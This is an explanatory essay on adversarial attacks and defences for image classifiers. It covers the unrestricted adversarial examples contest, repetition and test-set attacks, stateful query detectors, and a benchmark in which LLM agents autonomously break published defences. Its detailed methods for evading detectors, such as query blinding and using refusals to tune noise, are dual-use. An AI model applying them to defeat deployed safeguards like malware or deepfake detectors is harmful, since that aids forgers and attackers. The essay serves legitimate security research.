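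The problem extended beyond the warm-up. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, reporting on the Adversarial Vision Challenge, noted that gradient masking or noise inside the model was enough to defeat most attacks of the time. Brown and colleagues also expected many teams to unintentionally overfit their defences to the three attacks. Qin and Uesato's entry was a serious defence that involved real training, but a worthless defence could also have matched its 100% on SPSA and the boundary attack. The organisers needed a second phase to distinguish serious defences from worthless ones.

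### What happened to the contest

In September 2018 the organisers promised to launch the full contest once researchers had conclusively beaten the fixed attacks. After Qin and Uesato's entry, they announced on the project page that they were checking the claim with their advisory board and preparing the launch.

The page still carried that announcement in November 2025, but the organisers had written it in April 2020, according to the fuller copy at Ecosyste.ms. The project's code last changed on 17 September 2020, and Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing with data up to December 2025, gives the same date. By then the code was under the name of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, rather than Google.

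The list of issues at Ecosyste.ms shows that people kept asking questions. One user asked several, in late 2020 or early 2021 judging by their place in the list, about which of the supplied pictures counted as unambiguous and whether some training labels were wrong. Someone asked about the project's current status, probably in 2022. All these questions were still open when the service copied the list. The organisers' public pages contain neither a result of the check nor a cancellation, and they give no reason for the delay. This is not evidence that the organisers found the winning entry inadequate or thought the task hopeless.

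The perfect score remains its entrants' claim, recorded on the leaderboard. Anyone could have attacked the model with unrestricted images, since the code is public, but they had less reason to without a prize or a panel of judges.

### Inside the norm ball

Most research since 2018 has stayed with norm balls, where results are at least easy to compare. By 2021 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked and which only defeated the usual attacks. RobustBench, a public set of leaderboards, tests models in a standard way to help resolve this. On its best-known leaderboard, for CIFAR-10, an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

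The 2024 scaling study whose model kept 73.71% accuracy under this limit also projects that the method's accuracy will level off at about 90%, however much computing power goes into training. Human accuracy on the attack images levels off at about the same figure. If about ten percentage points of the model's 26% error rate come from images that people can't recognise either, the model still makes clear mistakes on roughly 16% of the pictures. An attacker who may choose the starting picture would then need about six tries on average to find one of these mistakes.

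These numbers do not carry over directly to telling birds from bicycles. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, some easily confused, its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and models must assign every image a class. The task is easier with two classes and the option to abstain, but attackers would not have to stay within a set distance of an existing image.

Claims of a sudden jump in robustness still need careful checking. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* proposed a defence that classifies a picture at several resolutions at once, adds random noise, and combines predictions from several layers of the network. It did well in standard tests, and people could recognise the attacker's target class in the changes that attacks produced. This seemed a good sign, because such a model appears to rely on the same features as people do. Later that year a group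 that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr found that the noise and the way of combining predictions had masked the gradient. Standard adaptive attacks then removed most of the robustness seen in the first tests. The defence was far more sophisticated than Brown and colleagues' few lines of code, but it had seemed robust for a similar reason.

### Can a machine do the attacking?

Re-examining a defence takes expert time, which is one reason weak ones survive. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language models can do this work on their own. Each model runs as an AI agent, meaning that it can write and run programs. The agent receives the code of a published defence and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of the pictures that stay inside the usual norm ball. In the main measure, a defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the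 altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

To collect defences, Carlini and colleagues started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that proposed clearly different defences and came with code. They could not get most of the code to run after several hours of work, usually because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. They ended up with 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a self-study course, which Google researchers had rewritten to be easy to analyse.

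The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, broke 30% of the real defences on its own, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%. Their results on the exercises were almost equal, at 79% and 75% respectively.

An earlier version of the benchmark paper, from March 2025, shows where agents got stuck. It splits an attack into four stages: running the defended model on a picture, making the whole calculation differentiable so that it has a gradient, taking one step along that gradient to check that it points somewhere useful, and repeating that step many times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent on real code, completed the first stage on 31 of the 51 defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow,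 a machine-learning toolkit, because they kept calling functions that it didn't have.

A defence that an agent fails to break is therefore not necessarily robust, since it may just be old and badly documented. Successful attacks are not always conclusive either. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have run some defences with poor settings, and some defences already had published attacks that the language models could have read about during training. But when they gave an agent the published attack directly, it did not do much better.

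For a contest like the one proposed in 2018, the score on the exercises may be the more relevant one. Defenders would have to submit readable code in a working container, which removes many of the obstacles that stopped the agents. The attacker's task would also be easier, because he would need only one clear mistake instead of having to halve the accuracy on 1,000 pictures. The March version reports that an attempt costs between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so organisers could afford to run such agents on every entry before staking money on it.

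The scores are also more than a year old, and newer agents can probably do better. *Claudini* reports that by 2026 agents were inventing their own attack algorithms, though against language models. All the attacks in AutoAdvExBench stay inside norm balls, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent could fool a classifier by photographing a heron from an odd angle or rendering one.

### Outside the norm ball

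Recent work on unrestricted images gives little reason to think that classifiers are close to making no confident mistakes. Fazlija, introducing a 2025 benchmark called SCOOTER, points out that simply changing an object's colour can fool leading vision models, even though anyone can see the change. Brown and colleagues' judges would easily recognise a red bird painted blue as a bird, but the change would be far over the limit in a norm-ball test.

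Image generators give attackers a more systematic method. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In *AdvDiffuser*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) nudge the unfinished picture at each step towards something the target classifier gets wrong, and the generator's next step pulls it back towards a natural appearance. They report success rates of nearly 100% against the most robust models then on RobustBench. Those models had learned to resist small pixel changes, which protected them very little against generated pictures.

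That result is weaker evidence about the contest than it looks. The judges might reject some of the images, because a generator steered towards an error can produce something that people find odd. The models on RobustBench also can't abstain, whereas a bird-or-bicycle classifier could decline to label anything that looks slightly synthetic.

SCOOTER collected human ratings of whether images had been manipulated. It contains 3,000 real images, 7,000 adversarial ones and over 34,000 ratings, or a little more than three per image, which is close to the number of judges that the 2018 draft required. Raters could spot the manipulation for all six attacks tested, three of which changed colours and three of which used diffusion models. This is a failure for an attacker trying to get a picture past a guard, but it would not matter in the contest, where a picture may look as manipulated as the attacker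 likes if it is photorealistic and plainly shows a bird.

Fazlija also tried GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, in place of the raters. It consistently detected the adversarial images from only four of the six attacks. Newer models may well do better, but if an organiser used one as a judge, attackers could fool it as well as the defence.

No measurement yet combines all the contest's conditions: a simple two-class task, a model that can abstain, attackers who know the model's weights and may submit any image, and people who check every label. The warm-up used the two-class task but restricted the attacks. AdvDiffuser's attacks were less restricted, but the classifiers it attacked could not abstain.

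## Why can an attacker defeat a fixed model by repeating one mistake?

Most classifiers get some ordinary inputs wrong, and an attacker who finds one can keep sending it for as long as the model stays the same. The attacker therefore doesn't always need a generated picture or a calculated pattern of pixels. A low error rate on random inputs delays this attack but doesn't stop it.

### From one mistake to thousands

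Gilmer and colleagues describe the test set attack in its simplest form. The attacker sends ordinary, unaltered inputs, like those in a test set, and waits for the model to get one wrong. Every norm-ball defence they surveyed made some errors on its test set, so all of them were vulnerable unless the rules prohibited the attack.

People with no training in machine learning already do something similar for fun. Not Hotdog is a phone app that labels photographs as hot dogs or not. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled it and found, among others, a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. To fool the app with the granola bar, somebody only had to take a photograph.

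Goodfellow adds an attack that relies on repetition. The attacker sends random ordinary inputs one at a time and checks each answer, which is easy because he knows what he sent. Once he gets a wrong answer, he sends that input for all his remaining attempts. A deterministic model with frozen parameters will give the same wrong answer every time. The attacker needs to see only the predicted label, not the model's weights or probabilities.

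Let $r$ be the model's ordinary error rate and $m$ the number of inputs the attacker can send. Finding a mistake takes $1/r$ inputs on average, so Goodfellow estimates the error rate under attack, $\tilde r$, as

$$\tilde r=\frac{m-\frac1r}{m}.$$

His example is a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of 2% and an attacker who may send 10,000 inputs. The attacker finds a mistake after 50 inputs on average and repeats it 9,950 times. Counting the first mistake, 99.51% of the answers are wrong. The formula leaves it out and gives 99.50%.

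For any $r$ above zero, $\tilde r$ approaches 100% as $m$ grows. Goodfellow estimates that the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 to keep $\tilde r$ to 5% over 10,000 inputs. He thinks this is impossible for many tasks, because even the best possible classifier would make more errors. This minimum, called the Bayes error rate, is above zero whenever some inputs are truly ambiguous. The objection is weaker in the bird-or-bicycle contest, because the judges discard ambiguous pictures.

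### An exact formula

Goodfellow's formula works well when the attacker has far more attempts than he needs, but it fails when $r$ is close to $1/m$. It gives an error rate of zero at $r=1/m$ and a negative one below that, because it treats every search as if it took exactly $1/r$ inputs. In practice, an attacker may find a mistake on his third try and cause almost $m$ errors, and the number of errors can't fall below zero even if he never finds one.

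Goodfellow doesn't give an exact formula, but his assumptions are enough to derive one. The answer to input number $j$ is wrong if the attacker has already found a mistake or finds one on that input. The probability of this is $1-(1-r)^j$. Averaging over all $m$ inputs gives

$$\tilde r_{\text{exact}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(1-(1-r)^j\big)=1-\frac{(1-r)\big(1-(1-r)^m\big)}{rm}.$$

With 10,000 inputs, the two formulas give these results:

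| Ordinary error rate | Goodfellow's formula | Exact expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 99.50% | 99.51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| 1 in 9,500 | 5.0% | 38.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −900% | 4.8% |

Keeping the error rate under attack to 5% therefore requires an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 100,000. This is ten times stricter than Goodfellow's estimate, so the correction strengthens his argument. The required rate is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so an attacker with a million attempts would lower it to about 1 in 10 million.

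Even then, the 5% is an average over very different outcomes. About nine times in ten, the attacker uses up his attempts without finding a mistake. In the remaining cases he finds one, and on average about half of all the answers are wrong.

### Why don't the usual defences stop it?

Adversarial training generally doesn't reduce errors on unaltered inputs and often increases them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gmail, which uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file so that it can send the file to the right malware scanner. Without adversarial training, the network was 99% accurate on ordinary files. Training against changes to 10 bytes reduced this to 97%, and training against changes to 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%.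 Someone sending ordinary files would find a mistake after about 100 tries without adversarial training, about 33 with the 10-byte training, and fewer than ten with the 15-byte training.

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no change within a norm ball can alter the model's answer. Goodfellow pointed out in his 2018 lecture that each proof covers only one particular norm ball. The proof also does not show that the original answer was right. If a model mislabels an unaltered picture and the proof holds around it, every picture in the ball gets the same wrong label, so an attacker can send thousands of slightly different copies that are all certain to work.

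Randomness makes the attack more complicated. Suppose the model draws its answer to each picture from fixed probabilities, and on some picture a wrong label is more likely than the true one. Let $p_y$ be the probability of the true label and $p_w$ that of the wrong one. Then

$$p_y\le p_w\quad\text{and}\quad p_y+p_w\le 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_y\le\tfrac12.$$

If an attacker finds a picture that a randomised model gets wrong at least half the time, he can keep sending it and at least half of the answers will be wrong. Finding such a picture takes more work than fooling a deterministic model, because a single wrong answer may have been a fluke. Goodfellow explains that the attacker has to estimate the error rate of each input he has tried, then decide whether to keep using the best one or look for a better one.

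Randomness can weaken a defence when the attacker needs only one error, because a small chance of error at each attempt adds up, as it did for the heron picture submitted 900 times. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a deterministic version that adds the same noise every time. On CIFAR-10, the random version was less robust to repeated attempts at every setting they tried, including the 100 noisy copies per vote that its inventors used.

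Lucas and colleagues also used conventional white-box methods to attack deterministic versions of three randomised defences. Two of these versions were about as robust as the originals. The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Some variation in the noise helped DiffPure, but most of its robustness came from the diffusion model's denoising.

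Whether randomness helps depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose two models each err 1% of the time. The consistent model always errs on the same 1% of pictures, while the random model has a 1% chance of erring on any picture at each attempt. An attacker who can use only one picture has a 1% chance of ever fooling the consistent model, but a 63% chance of fooling the random model within 100 attempts. An attacker who wants errors every time is better off against the consistent model. After trying about 100 pictures, he finds one it gets wrong and can then succeed every time by submitting it again, whereas each attempt against the random model still has only a 1% chance of success.

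The random model is fixed and makes errors, yet repetition gains the attacker almost nothing. This looks like a counterexample to Goodfellow's argument, but nobody knows how to build such a model for a difficult task. Anyone who had one could run it 100 times on each picture, take the most common answer and almost never be wrong. Real models get some pictures wrong most of the time, and an attacker can look for those pictures.

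A fixed rule for abstaining doesn't solve the problem either. Abstention lowers $r$, which now counts only the wrong labels that the model gives. Suppose a rule catches 90% of the mistakes of Goodfellow's CIFAR-10 classifier. The attacker then needs 500 inputs instead of 50 to find a mistake, and 95% of the answers to his 10,000 inputs are still wrong. A better rule would delay him longer, but once he finds a mistake that it misses, he can repeat that mistake until the model changes, for example by remembering earlier inputs and refusing to label copies.

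### Attacks that need a particular mistake

So far, any wrong answer has counted as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Goodfellow roughly estimates the chance that an input produces it by dividing the error rate by the number of classes $k$. For the ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier, this gives $0.02/10=0.002$, so the attacker needs to try about 500 inputs.

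That is still practical, and Goodfellow thinks it is also practical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In speech recognition the answer is a whole sentence, so there are far too many possible answers for a random search to find a particular wrong one. The division assumes that errors are spread evenly over the classes, but they rarely are. A model that tends to confuse cats with dogs will soon mistake some cat for a dog, but it may never mistake one for an airplane.

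Fixed randomness also works better against targeted attacks. With $k$ classes, if the attacker's chosen label is the most likely answer to some picture, its probability is at least $1/k$, but it may be below one half. With ten classes, the attacker is guaranteed only a 10% success rate. This doesn't help a defender in the bird-or-bicycle contest, where each picture has only one possible wrong label, so every attack is in effect targeted.

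### When can an attacker search and repeat?

The attack depends on making many attempts with little effort or risk. This may be impossible at Goodfellow's face-recognition gate, where any failure may lead to arrest. An intruder who keeps returning in different glasses looks more suspicious to the guard each time. He also needs the system to make a particular error, which is to mistake him for someone on the list of people with access.

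Private testing weakens this deterrent, but a low error rate still makes it harder to find someone who has a suitable face and can carry out the mission. If 1% of people could get in with the right glasses, a group of 20 would have about an 18% chance of including at least one of them. If 10% could, the chance would be about 88%.

Fake images are a much easier case for the attacker. Goodfellow imagines a detector that is 99% accurate on random real and fake pictures. Someone who wants to damage a political cause can upload many candidate fakes from anonymous accounts and see which ones the detector flags. If it misses 1% of fakes, he needs about 100 uploads. With a limit of ten uploads per account per day, he could still finish in a day by using ten accounts. Many different fakes would do the same damage, and he can spread the one that passes as widely as he likes. Because the detector has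 cleared it, people may believe it more readily than if no detector existed.

Later work makes similar assumptions about attackers. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) considers an attacker with no forensic training or graphics processor, who sees only whether a detector classifies his image as real or AI-generated. He looks up advice online and has a language model turn it into image-processing programs. The 99% accuracy in Goodfellow's example may be optimistic. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) cites research in which ready-made image detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult test sets. Precision is the share of flagged images that are AI-generated. It doesn't measure how many fakes get through, but the low figures suggest that these detectors were far from 99% accurate.

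Detectors are hard to protect from this kind of search because many people have good reasons to use them. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, consulted people from news organisations, technology companies and human rights work about who should have access. The dilemma is that a detector becomes easier to evade as more people can use it. A few forensic experts can keep a detector private and use it only on videos that could affect millions of people. A public website that accepts almost unlimited queries lets journalists check their sources but also lets forgers test their fakes. Publishing the trained model exposes it even more, since forgers can then search on their own computers.

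Gmail had this last problem, because Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail used. Nasr and colleagues searched for mistakes on their own copy and could fool it on 90% of files by changing 13 bytes. With Google's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF from one of their Gmail accounts to another. They had to remove the file's extension first, because Gmail otherwise appeared to use it to choose the scanner.

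Google then deployed a version of the network that scrambles its input with one round of a standard cipher and a secret key. Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitute models to attack it, but succeeded only 20% of the time, even with 50 changed bytes. This is a big improvement if each failure hurts the attacker. But if he can test files by mailing them to himself, he needs about five on average to find one that works.

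The attacker may not be able to exploit the same mistake for long, because Gmail also scans attachments for known malware. Once Google has identified his file, this scan can catch further copies even if the network misses them. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to make attacks expensive enough that the network was no longer the weakest part of the system, and they acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could still get past it.

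### Is it enough to make fewer mistakes?

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume a higher test error makes a system less secure. They also expect a model to be easier to attack if it errs on a larger volume of possible inputs. They recommend measuring errors on types of image changes that the developers kept out of training, such as rotations or noise, which they consider more reliable than trying to compute a worst case. They don't expect the classifier to provide all the security. A social network, for instance, can ban people who upload prohibited pictures and let users report pictures that its classifier misses.

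Goodfellow, a co-author, set out a different view in a separate part of the paper. He argued that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared by other models, and that their volume is usually irrelevant. His example was the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel by the same amount, choosing for each pixel the direction that increases the model's error. The method produces only one altered picture for each starting picture and size of change, so these pictures take up no volume, yet most undefended models get them wrong.

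He still took accuracy on ordinary inputs into account, and advised choosing a model based on an estimate of how often attackers will be present. In an ImageNet comparison from his lecture, one defended model was the better choice, despite its extra errors on ordinary pictures, only if at least 7.1% of the inputs came from attackers.

In the lecture he said that, of two models with the same volume of errors, he would prefer a random one that didn't keep making the same mistake on the same input. By 2019 he had gone further. He considered any fixed model, even a random one, a "sitting duck", and criticised the advice to reduce errors because it left this weakness in place.

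Much of the disagreement comes down to what a failed attempt costs. Suppose the defender catches the attacker with probability $d$ after each failed attempt, and that this ends the attack. The attacker's chance of finding a mistake before he is caught is

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)d}.$$

If $d$ is 10%, reducing the error rate from 2% to 0.2% cuts the attacker's chance from 17% to 2%. The advice of Gilmer and colleagues works well in such cases, which may include a face-recognition gate with an alert guard. If $d$ is zero and the attacker has unlimited time, he is certain to find a mistake at either error rate, though his search takes ten times longer at the lower one.

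Attackers in the 2018 contest would search on their own computers, where a failed attempt loses them only time. Even at one picture a minute, the slowest speed the draft allows, cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.2% would lengthen an average search from 50 minutes to a little over eight hours. A far lower error rate could make random search impractical, but a guided search might still succeed, as it did on the concentric spheres.

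## Would a defence that changes during use help to win?

If an attacker can exploit a fixed model by making it repeat one mistake, the defender can try to change the model before the attacker triggers that mistake again. Goodfellow recommends dynamic models, whose decision rules keep changing while they are in use. He also predicted that the winner of the 2018 contest would most likely need a defence against correlated attacks.

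The draft rules give little support to that prediction. A defence loses the contest after one confident mistake, so preventing a second doesn't help. Changing helps a model only if an input that fools the attacker's own copy no longer works when he submits it. Most of the changing defences that researchers have tested since 2019 instead look for suspicious series of queries or adapt to one picture at a time.

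### Remembering every input

Goodfellow's deliberately simple example of a dynamic model is a memorisation defence, in which the classifier stores every input it receives and abstains whenever one comes back. His CIFAR-10 classifier has a 2% error rate, and the attacker may send 10,000 inputs. Without the defence, an attacker who keeps resending the first input it misclassifies gets about 9,950 wrong answers. With the defence, the same attack gets one wrong answer and thousands of abstentions. The attacker does better by sending a new photograph every time, but still gets only about 200 wrong answers. On average, the attack can't raise the error rate above the ordinary 2%.

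A model that isn't allowed to abstain could answer each repeated input with a class chosen at random. With ten classes, an attacker who wants one particular wrong label would get it on 10% of the repeats. This would be disastrous in the bird-or-bicycle contest, because anyone could submit the same ordinary photograph of a bird several times, and the model would call each repeated copy a bicycle with probability one half.

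The memorisation defence also harms honest users. In Goodfellow's example, two people receive the same legitimate email, and each asks the server whether it is spam. The second query is a repeat, so the filter abstains, and if it treats abstentions as spam, the second person never sees the message. An attacker could exploit this by sending a copy of a rival's newsletter through the filter first. The problem does not show up on benchmarks because their test pictures are almost all different.

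An attacker can get past a defence that recognises only exact copies of earlier inputs by adding a little noise to each copy. The defender can respond by rejecting approximate matches too, but this risks rejecting honest users' photos of the same landmark. Goodfellow leaves open which side would win.

Goodfellow says the attacker wins in the white-box setting. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can run about 500,000 photographs through it, collect 10,000 different mistakes, and send each one once. The defence's memory never finds a match, so every answer is wrong. Goodfellow calls the defence impractical for real use and offers it only to show that a changing model can do better than any fixed one against at least one simple attack.

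### Making the attacker's knowledge go stale

Goodfellow hopes for a more sophisticated defence in a setting he calls "white fading to black box". The attacker gets a full description of the model at one moment, but the model then changes so unpredictably that the description soon becomes useless. A mistake the attacker found on Monday might no longer work on Tuesday, and the attacker would have no way to calculate a new one.

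A model that changes during use is hard to build because its decision boundary can't move very far or very fast. The boundary has to stay close to the true one, or the model will misjudge ordinary inputs, and a hasty update may ruin the model.

Goodfellow doubts that changing a defence during use would be enough on its own. He compares robustness to a logical AND, which is true only if all its conditions are true. A defence may need several parts, and adding one may have no measurable benefit until the others are in place. He suggests three things that could help.

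One option is to abstain near the decision boundary, where the limited room for movement makes the model's answers more predictable. Another is active learning, in which the model sends suspicious inputs to people for labelling. The memorisation defence can recognise a repeated input but cannot determine what it shows, and a person could supply that label.

The third aid is a limit on queries. Most honest users need only a few. At an error rate of 2%, a random search limited to ten queries a day would take five days on average to find an error, so changing the model substantially every few days could prevent an attacker with only one account from finding one in time.

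### What would change gain under the 2018 rules?

The contest's draft rules are specific enough to work out how a model that changes during use would fare, though neither Goodfellow nor Brown and colleagues do so.

Memory alone does not protect against a new attack image. The attacker searches on his own computer, so the organisers' copy of the model has never received the image he uploads, and that copy's first wrong answer breaks the defence. Memory helps mainly with old images, which a model can store and abstain on when it enters the contest. It can also abstain on them at the retest before the prize if it keeps its memory.

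For change to help against new images, mistakes have to expire. Let $s$ be the probability that a mistake from the attacker's copy still works on the organisers' copy, and suppose each image is an independent try. After $n$ submissions, the defence is unbroken with probability

$$(1-s)^n.$$

One team may submit 900 images in 90 days. To have an even chance of surviving them all, a defence needs $s$ to be below about 1 in 1,300, or about 1 in 26,000 against 20 such teams. Even if 99% of the mistakes attackers found in a model expired, a single team would need only 69 images, or a week's submissions, for an even chance of breaking it.

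The changes are also hard to keep unpredictable when attackers have the code. If the model switches rules according to the time, an attacker can set the clock forward on his copy. If it learns from the attack images it receives, he can feed his copy the same images, because the organisers publish them every week. The remaining option is to base the changes on secret random numbers, but this may conflict with the rule that attackers get complete access to the defence. Even if the review board allowed it, an attacker could generate a thousand possible future versions of the model and look for a picture that fools many of them. If he found several pictures that each fooled a different 5% of the versions, 14 submissions would give him a better than even chance of fooling the model.

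Research on transfer between models is also discouraging. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, adversarial examples transferred well between separate, undefended networks, and successive versions of one model would usually be more alike than those networks were.

Changes can also hurt the defender. A fixed model that has given a safe answer to an image will give it again at the retest, but a changed model might not. If the attackers have submitted 18,000 clear images, a changed model without a memory would need an error probability below about 1 in 350,000 per image to have a 95% chance of passing the retest.

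Goodfellow's prediction is still right in a weak sense, because contest attackers use what they learn from one query to choose the next, and the winner must withstand these correlated attacks. But a fixed model can do that if its mistakes are too rare or too well hidden for anyone to find, and under these rules, building such a model may be easier than building one that changes during use.

### Detectors that compare queries

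Researchers have made more progress on a related defence, which keeps the classifier fixed and uses a separate program to detect attacks. Black-box attacks on a picture usually send the model thousands of slightly different versions of it. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting this pattern. This requires remembering earlier queries, which the Adversarial Vision Challenge had prohibited.

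Their detector keeps a separate history for each account. A neural network $E$, called a similarity encoder, turns every picture into a list of 256 numbers. To train it, Chen and colleagues minimised

$$\|E(x_i)-E(x_p)\|_2^2+\max\big(0,\;m^2-\|E(x_j)-E(x_n)\|_2^2\big).$$

The first term brings a picture $x_i$ and an altered version of it, $x_p$, close together. The second pushes two different pictures, $x_j$ and $x_n$, at least $m$ apart. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar pictures in the account's history and averages their distances from the query. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account. The threshold would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if someone sent them in random order.

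Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they were detected often. The boundary attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, so the attacker would have needed about 288 accounts to fool the model once. NES, an attack that estimates gradients, needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, which is about as often as possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures and clears its history after each detection.

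Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence with a method they call query blinding. The attacker alters each query, for example by brightening or rotating the picture, so that the detector does not match it to earlier queries but the label stays the same. The best version, which used a neural network to alter the pictures, succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections, compared with 12 when they replaced the detector's encoder with plain pixel distance. If the service kept each query for 100 hours and the attacker waited for his query history to expire before each alarm, one adversarial example would take him more than a year.

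The detector does much less against the test set attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, because their classifier was 92% accurate, an attacker who accepts any error could expect to find one after about 13 ordinary pictures. Those pictures don't resemble each other, so the detector doesn't flag the search. The attacker could then send the misclassified picture about 50 times before the detector had enough copies to react, open a new account with an empty history, and continue with the same picture.

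Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, closed that gap by keeping one history for all accounts. To make the comparison fast enough, their system reduces each picture to a fingerprint in four steps:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes.
2. It writes all the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for some datasets. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and so 3,053 overlapping runs.
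3. It converts each run into a number with a one-way hash function, a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. A secret ingredient in the hash prevents attackers from computing fingerprints themselves.
4. It keeps the 50 largest numbers.

If a new fingerprint shares more than 25 of its 50 numbers with any stored one, the system refuses to answer. A small local change affects only the runs that contain it, so most of the fingerprint stays the same.

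Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight flagged four of the attacks after two to seven queries on average, and the boundary attack after 19 to 48. On CIFAR-10, the detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, so attackers who switched accounts succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time. An attacker could also stop at each refusal and wait for Blacklight to clear its records. If Blacklight cleared them once a day, the fastest attack would take about three years.

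Blacklight is in effect the memorisation defence with approximate matching, and it has the same two weaknesses. It doesn't stop an attacker with many different mistakes, and it refuses honest users who send the same picture. Li and colleagues report false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of pictures, but they measured this on standard test sets, which don't reflect how people share popular photographs.

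### How refusals help the attacker

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that such detectors are much weaker against an attacker who learns from their refusals. A refusal means that his last query was too similar to an earlier one, so he can use refusals to measure how similar his queries can be without being refused.

To estimate a gradient, the attacker needs the model's answers to several noisy copies of a picture. He sends a batch with a medium amount of noise and counts the refusals. If there are too many, he tries more noise, and if there are few, he tries less. By halving the range each time, he soon finds roughly the smallest amount of noise that the detector tolerates. He then uses that amount for his queries and replaces any that the detector still refuses. Feng and colleagues adjust the size of each step and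 the search for the decision boundary in the same way.

The attacker can also easily find out whether accounts share a history. He sends one picture repeatedly from a first account until the detector reacts, then sends it once from a second account. If the detector reacts immediately, the accounts share a history.

Feng and colleagues added this method to six existing attacks and tried them on four detectors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen, Carlini and Wagner. The success rate against the strongest detector had been close to zero, but the best of the improved attacks reached almost 100% against each of the four, on several datasets and with a practical number of queries. Various changes to the detectors did not help much. Li and colleagues had also tested attackers who added noise, but at levels fixed in advance. Too little noise led to detection and too much ruined the attack,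 whereas Feng's attacker finds the level in between.

A stricter detector would leave the attacker less room but refuse more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of stateful defences and relates them to the rate of false alarms. Researchers have kept looking for better measures of similarity. *AdvQDet* (2024) also compares each query with the most similar one in its history, and focuses on black-box attacks because most companies keep their models private.

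That condition rules out these detectors for the 2018 contest, and Chen and colleagues say their approach is not feasible in the white-box setting.

### Models that adapt to each picture

Another group of defences, called adaptive test-time defences, carries out extra calculations on every picture before labelling it. In a contest, these calculations run on the organisers' side. Some of these defences "purify" the picture, meaning they alter it to undo a suspected attack. Others adjust the model's parameters or internal signals.

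*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine defences that change during use, with white-box attacks designed for each. The table gives six of the results for CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The last column gives the accuracy of the same classifier without the defence's extra calculations.

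| What the defence does to each picture | Running time | Accuracy its inventors reported | Accuracy on re-examination | Fixed model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes altered versions of the picture get similar outputs | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Restores structure typical of natural images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
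| Makes the picture look less like an attack to a second network | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Increases the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Passes the picture's features through a stabilising layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

Five of the nine defences started from a fixed model that was already robust, and adaptation never improved that model and usually made it slightly worse. The other four started from models with almost no robustness. The best of these reached 33.7%, well below a good fixed model.

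The defence that increases confidence shows how such results can mislead. It takes the classifier's label for a picture, then changes the picture to make the classifier more certain of that label. This can't correct a wrong label, but it makes the confidence scores almost uniformly high, which removes information that many attacks use. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that uses only labels, the defended and undefended models did equally well.

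These defences also change in a different sense from the one Goodfellow had in mind. Most of them retain nothing from one picture to the next. Apart from any randomness, they repeat the same calculations on the same picture and give the same answer, so a picture that fools them once will fool them again. In the contest, an attacker could run the whole procedure on their own copy.

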